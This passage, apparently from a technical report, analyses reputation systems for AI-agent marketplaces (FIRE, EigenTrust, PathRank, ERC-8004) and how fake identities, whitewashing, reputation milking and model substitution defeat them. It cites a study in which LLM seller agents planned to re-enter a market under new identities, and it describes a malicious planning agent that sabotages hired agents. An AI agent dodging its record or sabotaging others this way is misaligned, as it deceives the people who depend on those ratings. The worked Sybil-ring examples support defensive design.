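Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, tested FIRE's use of references against targeted lies. Each client could have up to four "friend" providers. Some dishonest clients wrote inflated references for their friends, and others also gave unfairly low ratings to everyone else. FIRE clients did better than SPORAS clients except when every client greatly overrated its friends and greatly underrated the rest. FIRE then discarded every reference and lost the information in them. Moderate lies were harder to detect than large ones, as expected with a tolerance of 0.5.

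Huynh also let FIRE adjust its own settings. After each job, the delegator compares the result with each source's prediction and gradually raises or lowers that source's coefficient. In one test, entirely false information alternated between witnesses and references every 60 rounds, and the coefficients followed the changes. The delegator can also set the starting credibility of strangers to the average credibility of the witnesses it has already tested. This would make a flood of fake witnesses less effective over time, but it would also lower the credibility of honest newcomers.

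In the public Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed competitions, held from 2006 to 2008, each agent played an art appraiser who knew some periods well and others badly. Appraisers could buy opinions about paintings from their competitors, as well as reports on how reliable a competitor was. Huynh and Jennings were on the team whose agent won in 2006. The game revealed the paintings' true values after each round, so an appraiser could soon judge its competitors from its own purchases. Witnesses were less useful here than in a registry, where the importer may never learn how good a translation was. Success in the contest is therefore weak evidence about how much to trust witnesses in a registry.

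### How each source holds up against attack

Interaction trust is safe from fake identities and colluding raters, but not from reputation milking. Suppose a translator has done ten jobs for the same client, one per round, and earned +0.8 on each. If it then starts cheating and earns −1 each time, its interaction trust falls from 0.80 to 0.49, then to 0.22, and below zero after the third bad job. FIRE also has no rule for giving expensive jobs more weight.

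Witness reputation is open to Sybil attacks. If the translator in the worked example adds ten fake clients that each report +1, and the delegator's search reaches them, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.88. The later credibility check does not change this score while all the witnesses are untested; TRAVOS has the same problem. The attacker must get its fakes into the referral chain, but one fake acquaintance may be enough, since it can refer the delegator to two more fakes, which can each do the same.

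Certified reputation is even easier to exploit, because the provider decides what the delegator sees. The signatures prevent it from altering references, but it can withhold bad ones. A translator that starts cheating can keep presenting its old references. As these age, their reliability falls, but their average rating stays the same. Clients also have a reason to write kind references, because the provider reads them and may retaliate. Huynh and colleagues mention this problem but do not model it.

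References also make whitewashing easier. A provider that returns under a new name has no record, so FIRE cannot score it. In the simulations, clients occasionally tried such unknown providers and estimated their likely gain as the average of what they had seen, so a new name already helps a provider with a terrible record. If the provider also creates three fake clients to sign references of +0.9, it starts with a score of 0.90. Halving the weight of references from strangers doesn't change this score, because all three are discounted equally and their weighted average stays the same. To carry out the attack, the provider pays for four identities, its own new one and those of the three clients.

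Role-based trust depends on who assigns the roles. Suppose the importer's owner writes a full-strength rule that members of a translators' association deliver work worth +0.8. The rule gets a weight of 1, more than both witnesses together, and raises the translator's score from 0.47 to 0.63. If the agent accepts the provider's own claim of membership, any cheat can get the same benefit by claiming to be a member. If it checks with the association, a cheat must pass the association's admission process, which may be much harder than making a false claim. But the rule stays at full strength until someone changes it, even if the provider's work gets worse.

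### FIRE compared with a model in which providers choose

In *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Lygizou and Kalles (2025) compared FIRE with their own model, Create Assemblies (CA), which they based on how connections between neurons get stronger or weaker. In CA, the delegator broadcasts the task to all nearby providers instead of choosing one, and each provider decides whether it is good enough to accept.

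For each client and type of task, a provider keeps an estimate w, between 0 and 1, of its chance of success. The estimate starts at 0.5 if the provider has no experience of the task, and the provider accepts the job only if w is at least 0.5. After a success, w rises by 0.1 × (1 − w), and after a failure it falls by the same amount. If nobody accepts, the client repeats its request with a lower quality standard.

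An earlier comparison by Lygizou and Kalles had found CA better when clients came and went, and FIRE better when providers came and went or switched type. They then changed CA so that a provider whose last job brought the client no gain labels itself "bad" and refuses any task that requires at least neutral quality. They tested the new version in a market like the one that Huynh and colleagues had used:

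| Change in the market | Which clients gained more |
|---|---|
| None | CA, except on the first job |
| Providers' quality drifts | CA in most early jobs, FIRE slightly later on |
| Providers switch type (2% chance per round) | CA, except on the first job |
| Up to 10% of providers replaced per round | CA |
| Up to 30% of providers replaced per round | FIRE |
| Up to 10% of clients replaced per round | CA |
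| Clients or providers move | CA, except on the first job |
| All kinds of change at once, at low rates | CA |

The results follow from where each model keeps its information. FIRE depends on clients as witnesses, so it loses evidence when clients leave. In CA, each provider stores its own record, so losing clients matters little. But with 30% turnover many providers are new, and a new provider in CA has to discover its limits by attempting tasks, which hurts its clients when it fails.

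CA's good results depend on honest providers, because the self-labelling rule relies on a provider that does bad work to admit it and step back. Lygizou and Kalles assume this honesty in their experiments and acknowledge that a dishonest provider could accept a job it knows it will do badly. They suggest financial penalties to deter this but did not test any.

They also argue that whitewashing and reputation milking do not work against CA, because clients do not select providers and so a good reputation brings no extra work. This is true, but a cheat in CA doesn't need a good reputation to get work. If the importer's agent broadcast its contract to the twenty translators, an incompetent translator could take the job by accepting it.

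## EigenTrust and the limits of defence against fake identities

TRAVOS and FIRE check witnesses against the delegator's own experience, which doesn't help a delegator that has none. Another approach is to judge raters by the ratings they receive, so that praise from a well-regarded agent counts for more than praise from an unknown one. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where users often downloaded fake or damaged files from strangers. EigenTrust works much like Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page higher when other highly ranked pages link to it.

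### How EigenTrust computes a score

In EigenTrust, every agent can be both a rater and a provider. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad outcomes with every other agent from its good ones. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
2. Each agent divides these numbers by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j.
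3. All agents start with equal scores. The system then replaces each agent's score tⱼ with the sum of cᵢⱼtᵢ over all raters i, and repeats this until the scores stop changing.

The second step prevents a liar from gaining influence by claiming a million good outcomes, because each agent can only hand out its own score. It also loses information, because a client gives zero both to a provider that botched every job and to one it has never hired. The scores are only relative, so the top agent in a bad network may still be mediocre.

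Suppose four translation agents, A, B, C and D, subcontract work to each other. After the subtraction, A has +4 for B, +4 for C and −2 for D. The −2 counts as zero, so A splits its score equally between B and C. B has +3 for A and +3 for C, so it splits its score equally between them. C has +4 for A and +2 for D, so it gives two thirds of its score to A and one third to D. D has only a +1 for A, so it gives its whole score to A.

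| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Settled | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Once the values settle, another round doesn't change them. For example, A receives 0.10 from B, 0.20 from C and 0.10 from D, which again adds up to 0.40.

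Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of a random walk. A walker moves from agent to agent, choosing the next one in proportion to the current agent's ratings. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

### Adding a ring of fake agents

Now suppose D's owner registers two fake agents, E and F, and D stops rating A. D, E and F each split their ratings equally between the other two. C still gives D a third of its trust because D did good work for C. The walker eventually steps from C to D and can then move only among D, E and F. The scores of A, B and C fall to zero, and D, E and F each end up with a third of the trust.

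A large ring of fake identities doesn't need a satisfied client to gain trust. If 100 fakes rate only each other, and the four original agents have never dealt with them, the fakes start with 100 of the 104 equal shares of trust and keep them.

To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues add a short list of pretrusted peers, such as the network's designers. In each round, the system takes a fraction *a* of everyone's trust and gives it to the pretrusted peers. This is equivalent to the walker jumping to a pretrusted peer with probability *a* at every step. The 100 unconnected fakes then score zero, because no path leads to them.

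The ring around D does have a path leading to it, through C. The table shows what happens if A is the only pretrusted agent and a is 0.2.

| Agent | No fakes | Ring | No fakes, A pretrusted | Ring, A pretrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| E (fake) | – | 0.33 | – | 0.08 |
| F (fake) | – | 0.33 | – | 0.08 |

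The pretrusted agent keeps the honest agents at the top of the ranking and limits the ring's total score, however many fakes there are. The ring loses a fifth of its trust to A in every round, and only C's ratings replace it. The loss and the gain balance when the ring's total is (1 − a)/a times the trust that C gives it, which here is four times. C gives D a third of 0.21, or about 0.07, so the ring holds about 0.28.

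But D's score has still risen from 0.07 to 0.12, and D can do better with fewer fakes. If it registers a single fake account and the two rate only each other, D scores 0.153, more than the honest agent B, which scores 0.148.

### The original simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with 63 good peers, three of them pretrusted. They added malicious peers, up to 70% of the network. Downloaders usually chose a source at random, with probability proportional to its score, but one time in ten they chose a peer with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance. When downloaders always chose the highest-scoring peer instead, one peer gradually took over almost all the traffic.

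In one test of EigenTrust, the malicious peers always sent bad files and formed a chain in which each rated the next highly. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad when users chose sources at random, and about 10% were bad when they used EigenTrust. Some of that 10% came from good peers, which sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

Malicious peers were more successful when they also sent some good files. In a smaller network, 20 of 73 peers were malicious and sent a mixture of good and bad files. They did the most damage when half their files were good. In that case, 28% of all downloads were bad.

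The attackers needed even less effort per bad download when they divided the work. Some malicious peers acted as "spies". They sent only good files, so downloaders had no reason to mark them down, and they gave all their trust to partners that sent only bad files. With about 500 good uploads, this group achieved around 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for attackers that mixed good and bad files.

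The simulations left out the attack that matters most for an open registry. Kamvar and colleagues discuss an adversary that creates thousands of peers, sends one bad file from each, and then replaces that peer with a new one. It could dominate the 10% of traffic reserved for unknown peers, so honest newcomers would almost never get a first job. They suggest making each new user solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, but this would also keep legitimate AI agents out of the registry.

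The simulations also assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the proposed system, several peers calculate each score and take a majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a collective with more than 40% of the network could influence the result.

*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) disputed that EigenTrust resists collusion at all. In its simulated market, one fake account measurably raised an attacker's score, and using 50 fake accounts more than doubled it. The two findings are compatible because the attackers started with different amounts of trust. The ring members in the original test always sent bad files, so honest peers gave them almost no trust to multiply, whereas Traupman's attackers already had some reputation, like D in the example. Traupman's case is more worrying for a delegator, because a translation agent that does some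 real work can easily get a few good ratings.

Traupman also found that EigenTrust scores rise with the number of satisfied clients and are unaffected by most complaints, so they favour experienced agents over reliable ones. The pretrusted peers are another weak point. When a pretrusted peer created fakes, those fakes scored on average nine times as high as other attackers' fakes.

### Why no formula can fix this

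The term "Sybil attack" comes from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can prevent Sybil attacks only under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Without such an authority, a network can test newcomers only by making each one use up some resource, such as computing time. The network can count separate owners this way only if they all have about the same resources. It must also test everyone at once, or one machine could pass the tests for several identities in turn. The network could instead accept newcomers that existing members vouch for, but each newcomer would then need the support of more members than there are dishonest ones. An agent registry meets none of these conditions, because its members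 join at different times and some have thousands of times more computing power than others.

Douceur's result is about keeping fakes out. A reputation system might still try to make them useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of scoring rules cannot do this. They considered two kinds of protection:

- A score is *value-Sybil-proof* if an owner can never use fakes to get a higher score for any of its identities than it would have had without them.
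- A score is *rank-Sybil-proof* if an owner can never use fakes to bring one of its identities level with, or above, an agent that used to rank higher.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no *symmetric* reputation function is rank-Sybil-proof, apart from useless ones, such as a function that gives everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. EigenTrust without pretrusted peers is symmetric, and so is a plain average.

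A copying attack shows why. Suppose D's owner registers four fakes, A*, B*, C* and D*, which rate each other exactly as A, B, C and D do. The network now has two identical halves, and swapping them leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give A and A* the same score. In the example, EigenTrust gives each of them 0.20, which moves D's owner from last place to joint first without doing any work.

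The attack works against EigenTrust and every other formula that uses only the pattern of ratings. An attacker can copy that pattern from any registry that publishes its ratings. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), include a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

The theorem does not cover EigenTrust with pretrusted peers, although Traupman argues that it does because the same pretrusted list serves every user. The list names particular agents, so under the definition above the function is not symmetric, and the copying attack fails because A* isn't on the list. But an asymmetric function can still be vulnerable. D overtook B with one fake account even though A was pretrusted.

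### Scores from one delegator's viewpoint

Some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. They usually calculate reputations starting from one particular agent, in this case the delegator. The copying attack fails against them because the delegator knows which agent in the network is itself, and a copy of it has no special status.

PathRank, one of the examples in Loiseau's slides, ranks agents by their distance from the delegator. Suppose the length of each link is 1 divided by the rating, so that higher ratings make shorter links. In the four-agent example, B and C are each at distance 1/4 from A. The shortest path from A to D goes through C and has length 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

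Any fake that depends on D's recommendation is farther away than D. Fakes can't bring D closer, since any path through them has already passed through D. D can't push back the agents ahead of it, because their shortest paths don't go through D. PathRank is therefore value- and rank-Sybil-proof. Maximum flow, another asymmetric score, combines many paths instead of using only the shortest. *Anduin* (2026) applies it to payments between agents.

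This protection is limited because it covers each identity separately. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) discuss an argument by Seuken and Parkes that also applies to personal scores. Suppose D has done good work for a delegator, and then reports that a stranger, K, did good work for D. If the score uses recommendations at all, K gets some credit. But D can make the same report about a fake identity, which gets the same credit because the delegator sees the same pattern with only the name changed.

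D can do this as often as it likes. With PathRank, a hundred fakes would all rank below D, but each might still rank high enough to win a job and botch it. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure an attack by the ratio of the total score of all the attacker's identities to what the attacker earned through honest work. They consider it a serious failure if this ratio grows without limit as the number of fakes increases.

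Other defences look for the boundary between honest agents and fakes. SybilGuard and SybilRank, both designed for social networks, send short random walks out from honest members and rely on the assumption that few links lead to the fakes. That may be reasonable for friendships, which take time to form, but it is a weaker assumption for AI agents, because a fake that translates competently can earn a link from every client that gives it a small job.

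### What a personal score costs

Personal scores don't provide a single ranking that everyone can use. In the four-agent example, A is closer to B than to D, but C is equally close to both, so A prefers B and C has no preference. A registry therefore can't print one PathRank score next to each provider that is correct for every delegator, and someone has to calculate the scores separately for each one.

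The other drawback is that a delegator gets no score for any provider it cannot reach through a chain of ratings. The importer's agent has never hired anyone, so no chain connects it to any of the twenty translators. An established delegator has a milder form of this problem with honest newcomers that none of its contacts have hired.

The importer's agent could borrow a viewpoint, for example by starting from the ratings of the importer's trade association. Similarly, EigenTrust treats an agent with no ratings of its own as trusting the pretrusted peers. In both cases, the result is only as good as the starting point. If the association has carelessly hired a dishonest translator, the fake identities behind that translator become reachable too.

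### Two rankings for AI agents

Two recent proposals adapt PageRank to AI agents. Both produce a public ranking, so they need some protection against fake identities besides the pattern of ratings.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, point out that PageRank could use the links between web pages because they were public, whereas only the two agents involved know about a delegation. They propose that each delegator regularly publish a signed summary for every provider and type of task. The summary contains the number of calls and successes, with totals for quality, delay, cost and risk, but none of the messages.

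Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, builds two networks from these summaries. In the usage network, a link is stronger if the delegator hires the provider more often. In the competence network, the strength also depends on how well the jobs went. The algorithm computes a score on each network by repeated averaging, as in EigenTrust, and combines the two. Reports count for less as they age, with a suggested half-life of one to seven days, and newcomers get a small starting score so that they are not overlooked.

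Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank-UC in a simulation that included sudden changes in performance and adversarial agents. It did better than ranking by usage alone or by competence alone, and they report that it resisted Sybil-style manipulation. This is modest evidence, because they designed both the algorithm and the simulated attackers' behaviour, and a real attacker could study the published rules first.

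The theorem suggests that lasting protection has to come from the safeguards around the algorithm. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose several:

- Reports from verified agents, or from agents that have put money at stake, count for more.
- New identities start with little influence and gain it over several reporting periods.
- Providers can confirm how many calls they received, which exposes delegators that invent them.
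- The marketplace audits a random 1% to 5% of the reported relationships, and looks for tight clusters of agents with a sudden rise in mutual calls.

Confirmation by the provider is useless against a ring, because the same owner controls both sides and can make their numbers match. A patient owner can also wait out the starting period with many identities at once. Verification and stakes look more promising because their cost to the owner grows with the number of fakes, provided the verifier checks who owns an agent, not just whether it has a valid key.

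The second proposal, *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026), is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards. It has a single author and no standing as a standard, and the May 2026 version expired in early November.

In Hori's design, a delegator signs a record of each job. A success adds 1 point to the link between the delegator and the provider, a partial success adds 0.5, a timeout subtracts 0.2, and a failure subtracts 0.5. The points lose half their value every 90 days. A version of PageRank then turns the links into separate scores for each category of task. The system publishes an agent's score once the agent has at least ten records.

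Under these weights, an unreliable provider can score higher than a reliable one. If a provider succeeds at 40 recent jobs for a client and fails at 60, its link is worth 40 − 30, or 10 points. A provider that succeeds at all nine of its jobs gets only 9 points.

The formula also divides 15% of the total score equally among all agents. If 9,000 of 10,000 agents are fakes, they receive 90% of that 15% and can pass it to any agent their owner wants to promote. The draft tries to prevent this with a rule that new agents have no score until an established agent delegates to them, but it doesn't define "established" or explain how the rule fits with the formula.

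Another rule discounts clusters of agents that delegate only to each other and always report success. An owner could evade this rule by having the fakes occasionally report a failure or hire one outsider. Hori also gives more weight to records signed by both parties, which favours a ring of fakes because its owner holds both keys. The draft states that its rules prevent fake agents from inflating scores, but includes no supporting proof or experiment.

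## Agents that discard a bad record

Whitewashing, or returning under a new name to escape a bad record, needs only one identity at a time. EigenTrust and PathRank make it pointless by giving unknown agents no score, but this also shuts out honest newcomers.

Most other systems give newcomers some initial reputation, which a cheat can get repeatedly by registering under new names. In the Beta system a newcomer starts at 0.5, so any provider with more bad outcomes than good ones improves its score by re-registering. The provider with 2 good and 8 bad outcomes, at 0.25, would need six successes in a row to reach 0.5 under its old name. If it re-registers, it starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after three successes.

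*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft from the company Nomotic, recommends giving new agents a score between 0.40 and 0.60 and reserves 0.00 for proven cheats. An agent with a score of 0.2 could therefore at least double it by returning under a new identity. The draft's strongest identity check requires either control of a web domain or an entry in a public log, but an owner can buy another domain, and the log option doesn't require a domain at all.

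LLM agents may think of this tactic without prompting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the reasoning of LLM sellers in a simulated market that relied only on ratings, and found an intention to re-enter under a new identity at a rate of about 63%.

### A game in which anyone can start again

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what free identity changes do to cooperation. In their game, a large population meets in random pairs, round after round. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and earns the following:

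| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and new players replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. An accurate public history shows what every identifier has done, but a player that changes its identifier looks exactly like a newcomer.

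If identifiers are permanent, a mild rule is enough for full cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but cheat for one round against any player that broke the rule in the previous round. A player that breaks the rule by cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if it is still in the game. Cheating therefore brings no net gain unless more than half the players leave every round.

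With free identifiers the same rule fails. The cheat gains 1, drops its name, and meets only cooperative partners in the next round.

The players could instead deter cheating by threatening that if anyone cheats, everyone will cheat forever. But one malicious player or one honest mistake then destroys all cooperation, and in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

### What newcomers have to pay

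A sturdier rule is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". In some rounds, established players cheat the newcomers they meet without losing their good standing, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. A player that cheats at any other time loses its good standing and has to return as a newcomer.

Suppose 10% of players leave each round, and call the share of dues rounds q. A player that cheats an established partner gains 1 immediately. It has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game for the next round, now as a newcomer. If that is a dues round, two things can happen:

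- With probability 0.9 it meets an established player and earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- With probability 0.1 it meets another newcomer and earns 1. Had it kept its standing, it would have cheated that newcomer and earned 2, so it loses 1.

The expected loss is 0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71q. An agent no longer gains from cheating when this loss reaches 1, so q, the share of rounds that are dues rounds, must be at least 58%.

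A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first round and 1.06 in each later one, compared with 1 in every round if everyone cooperated. It recovers about half of its dues by cheating later newcomers. The rest is lost, because a cheated newcomer loses 2 while the established player gains only 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 0.947.

The loss per round is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. It is 0.5% when 1% of players leave and 11% when 20% do, so the loss from dues is largest in a market with many new arrivals.

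Nobody in this market deliberately breaks the rule, so nearly all newcomers really are new. The few others are players who made a mistake or accidentally lost their identifier. Newcomers still have to pay, because otherwise established players would start cheating and returning under new identifiers. Evidence that most newcomers are honest therefore doesn't justify ending the charge.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable rule does noticeably better if the population is large, turnover is below 30% and players occasionally make mistakes. They first showed that established players must earn enough more than newcomers, or somebody would cheat and start again. They then showed that the least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take something from newcomers. A probation period with tiny jobs also creates a gap, but it wastes more because nobody receives what the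 newcomers lose.

In a translation market, dues might be low introductory prices, which benefit the client. The game is simpler than such a market because all its players are equally capable, so a record shows only whether a player has behaved. A real newcomer may also be bad at translating, which gives delegators a second reason to be cautious.

### Four ways to make a new name expensive

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Effect on honest newcomers |
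|---|---|---|
| Low starting score | Newcomers, and delegators who overlook good ones | A long wait for well-paid work |
| Entry fee | Everyone who joins | Keeps out small or short-lived providers |
| Forfeitable deposit | Honest providers, whose money is tied up, and whoever judges disputes | Small if the deposit grows with the business |
| One identifier per principal | Whoever checks identities, and principals who give up some privacy | Almost none after registration |

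**Low starting scores.** Changing the Beta formula to (r + 1) / (r + s + 10) starts newcomers at 0.1. A provider then gains from taking a new name only if it has more than nine failures per success. But an honest newcomer needs 35 straight successes to reach 0.8, instead of the three needed under the original formula.

A probation period deters cheats only if it burdens them. ClawHub, the main marketplace for add-on skills for the OpenClaw agent, let anyone publish from an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. A week's wait is a weak barrier because an attacker can let any number of accounts age at once.

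An entry fee replaces dues with money, which the system can share among existing players so that nothing is wasted. But sharing the money gives players a reason to stay longer, and those who leave early never earn their fee back.

Differences in wealth are a bigger problem. In the game with 10% turnover, a fee worth 1.11 to the player is enough to deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick consider rich players who value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. Deterring them takes a fee of 111, so a poor player, who expects to earn only about 10 during its stay, would never join. In an agent registry, the rich player might be a company with thousands of agents and the poor one a freelance translator with a single agent.

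A provider that posts a forfeitable deposit gets it back if it behaves, so an honest provider's only cost is having the money tied up. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a provider that can cheat, lose its reputation and start again. The following example uses the paper's parameter values, scaled to euros, and assumes that reputations change very slowly.

A better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. For example, a top-rated provider handles €1,000 of clients' money per period and keeps 6% as its fee. Each period's income counts for 10% less than the previous period's, so honest work is worth €600 in total. If the provider cheats, it takes €700, pays €50 to re-enter, and earns about €5 more under a new name that never attracts much business. Cheating is therefore worth about €655, more than honest work. A less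 reputable provider that handles €300 stays honest, because honesty is worth €180 to it and cheating only €165.

Now suppose the provider must deposit 10% of the money it handles, and tying up that deposit costs it 3% of the deposit per period. For the top-rated provider, the value of cheating falls to €555 and the value of honesty to €570, so it stays honest. The deposit cuts its honest income by 5%, from €60 to €57 per period. Gatta and colleagues also proved that a larger deposit never raises the quality that an honest provider finds worth delivering, and may lower it. These results come from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet fitted its values to a real agent market.

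Someone must also decide when a provider forfeits its deposit, which is why Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in plain fees. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for agent marketplaces, lists an attack on this step in which a malicious planning agent sends corrupted instructions so that the specialists it hires fail their checks and lose their stakes. Chishti and colleagues suggest requiring higher stakes, restricted trial jobs or demonstration tasks from unproven agents, but leave the right balance to future experiments.

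**One identifier per principal.** Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", where a trusted intermediary gives each person at most one identifier per market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify an identifier without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to an applicant sealing a new identifier in an envelope with carbon paper and signing the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has never applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the identifier inside.

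Participants can still use ordinary identifiers, but everyone distrusts them. The mild one-round punishment works again, and honest newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment at first. The scheme fails if people can borrow other people's identities. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people must turn up in person to get their one pseudonym.

An AI agent can't appear in person, so its principal has to, and many principals are companies. The original design in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires a verified legal entity behind every agent. This makes new identities more expensive, but a determined owner can still get one by registering another company. Legal verification of companies therefore works more like a high entry fee than a once-only identifier.

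### When the name stays and the agent changes

None of these remedies helps if the operator keeps the agent's name but replaces the model, prompt or tools behind it. This is the reverse of whitewashing, because the agent keeps its good record but no longer behaves in the way that earned it.

When Gatta and colleagues solved their model numerically, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations if the agent could keep its old name and part of its record than if it had to start again. So if a registry barely reacts to bad work, agents that cheat and keep their names may be a worse problem than whitewashing.

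Researchers have measured such changes mostly for models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the network addresses at which companies serve a named model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a very short prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 likely changes at 29 endpoints. Their test can detect a single step of additional training, so many of these changes may have been harmless. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

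Some changes do matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also mentions three incidents that year in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the hidden instructions of the chatbot Grok.

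Deliberate substitution seems common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints advertised as providing access to well-known models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version.

Swapping the model only some of the time is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) used only the returned text to look for providers that send one request in ten to a different model. It detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in no more than 7% of tests on honest endpoints. A provider can also save money by running the same model at lower numerical precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished two precision levels perfectly for one model, but its accuracy score for another was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5.

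These tests would be difficult to use on the importer's translator. They require sending chosen prompts directly to a model, but a translation agent adds its own instructions and may return only a translation. They would also not detect a change in which the operator keeps the same model but removes the step where a second model checks the legal terms.

### Tying a record to the code or the owner

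*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Binding Agent ID (BAID) that ties an agent's identity to both its code and its owner. BAID computes a fingerprint from the agent's program, configuration and verified owner. The configuration can include the model's weights, the prompt template and the tool permissions, and changing any of these changes the fingerprint. The owner signs each update, creating a chain of versions. A delegator could then see that a translator earned its forty good ratings with version 7 and now runs version 8.

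| Record tied to | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A name or key | Whether the same key is in use | A new model, prompt, tool or owner |
| Code and configuration | A new program, prompt or model file | Changes inside outside services, and a new owner running the same code |
| A verified owner | The same owner returning under a new name | Any change to the agent, and a sale of the whole company |

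Combining code and owner still leaves a large gap. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, so the operator has no model file to fingerprint. The original BAID design handles this with a proof that a response came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's. But the proof doesn't show which model on that server wrote the response, so it would miss the kind of change that endpoint monitoring is meant to detect.

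The proofs are also slow. Zhang and colleagues' prototype took about 50 seconds to prove a step with 1 KB of data and more than 180 seconds for 16 KB, though checking either proof took less than a tenth of a second. The importer's thirty-page contract would probably be several times larger than 16 KB. The researchers therefore propose checking the code at start-up, auditing logs periodically, and saving the most demanding proofs for disputes.

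Even a perfect fingerprint shows only that something changed, so the registry must still decide what to do with the old record. If it keeps the whole record, an operator can win jobs based on work that a better version did. If it resets the record to zero, an honest operator must rebuild its reputation after every improvement and may put off fixing bugs. As a compromise, the registry could give the old ratings less weight and retest the agent. *SYLVA* includes random test jobs at a rate of 5% to 10%, which could reveal a drop in quality whatever its cause, if someone can judge the results.

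Proof of identity can also make delegators too trusting. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested LLM agents in three software frameworks and found that verifying the identities shown to them increased one measure of harm in all three, because it made the names more credible. Hiding the names improved 20 of 24 results, but it also prevents delegators from using reputations.

### Selling a good record

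An operator can also sell an agent's identity along with its record. In the registry standard ERC-8004, for example, each identity is a transferable token. In systems without such tokens, the seller can hand over the account or its cryptographic key.

Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis in which transferring names has different effects. In one, skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, being able to sell a name keeps its owner honest. A provider about to retire would normally have nothing to lose by cheating its last clients, but if it can sell its name, cheating would lower the price.

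The second effect depends on who buys the name. In the €1,000 example without a deposit, the top-rated name is worth €600 to a buyer who plans to work honestly and €700 to one who plans to take the clients' money and vanish, so the cheat can outbid the honest buyer. A 10% deposit was enough to keep the original owner honest, but here it only narrows the gap, to €600 for the cheat and €570 for the honest buyer, because a buyer who vanishes never pays to re-enter. At 15%, the name is worth €550 to the cheat and €555 to the honest buyer, who can then win the sale.

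## The ERC-8004 reputation registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and their ratings on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public databases that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in *ERC-8004*. They work at the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and other blockchains now have their own copies. Because all the records are public, researchers can measure what happens when anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it.

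### Three registries

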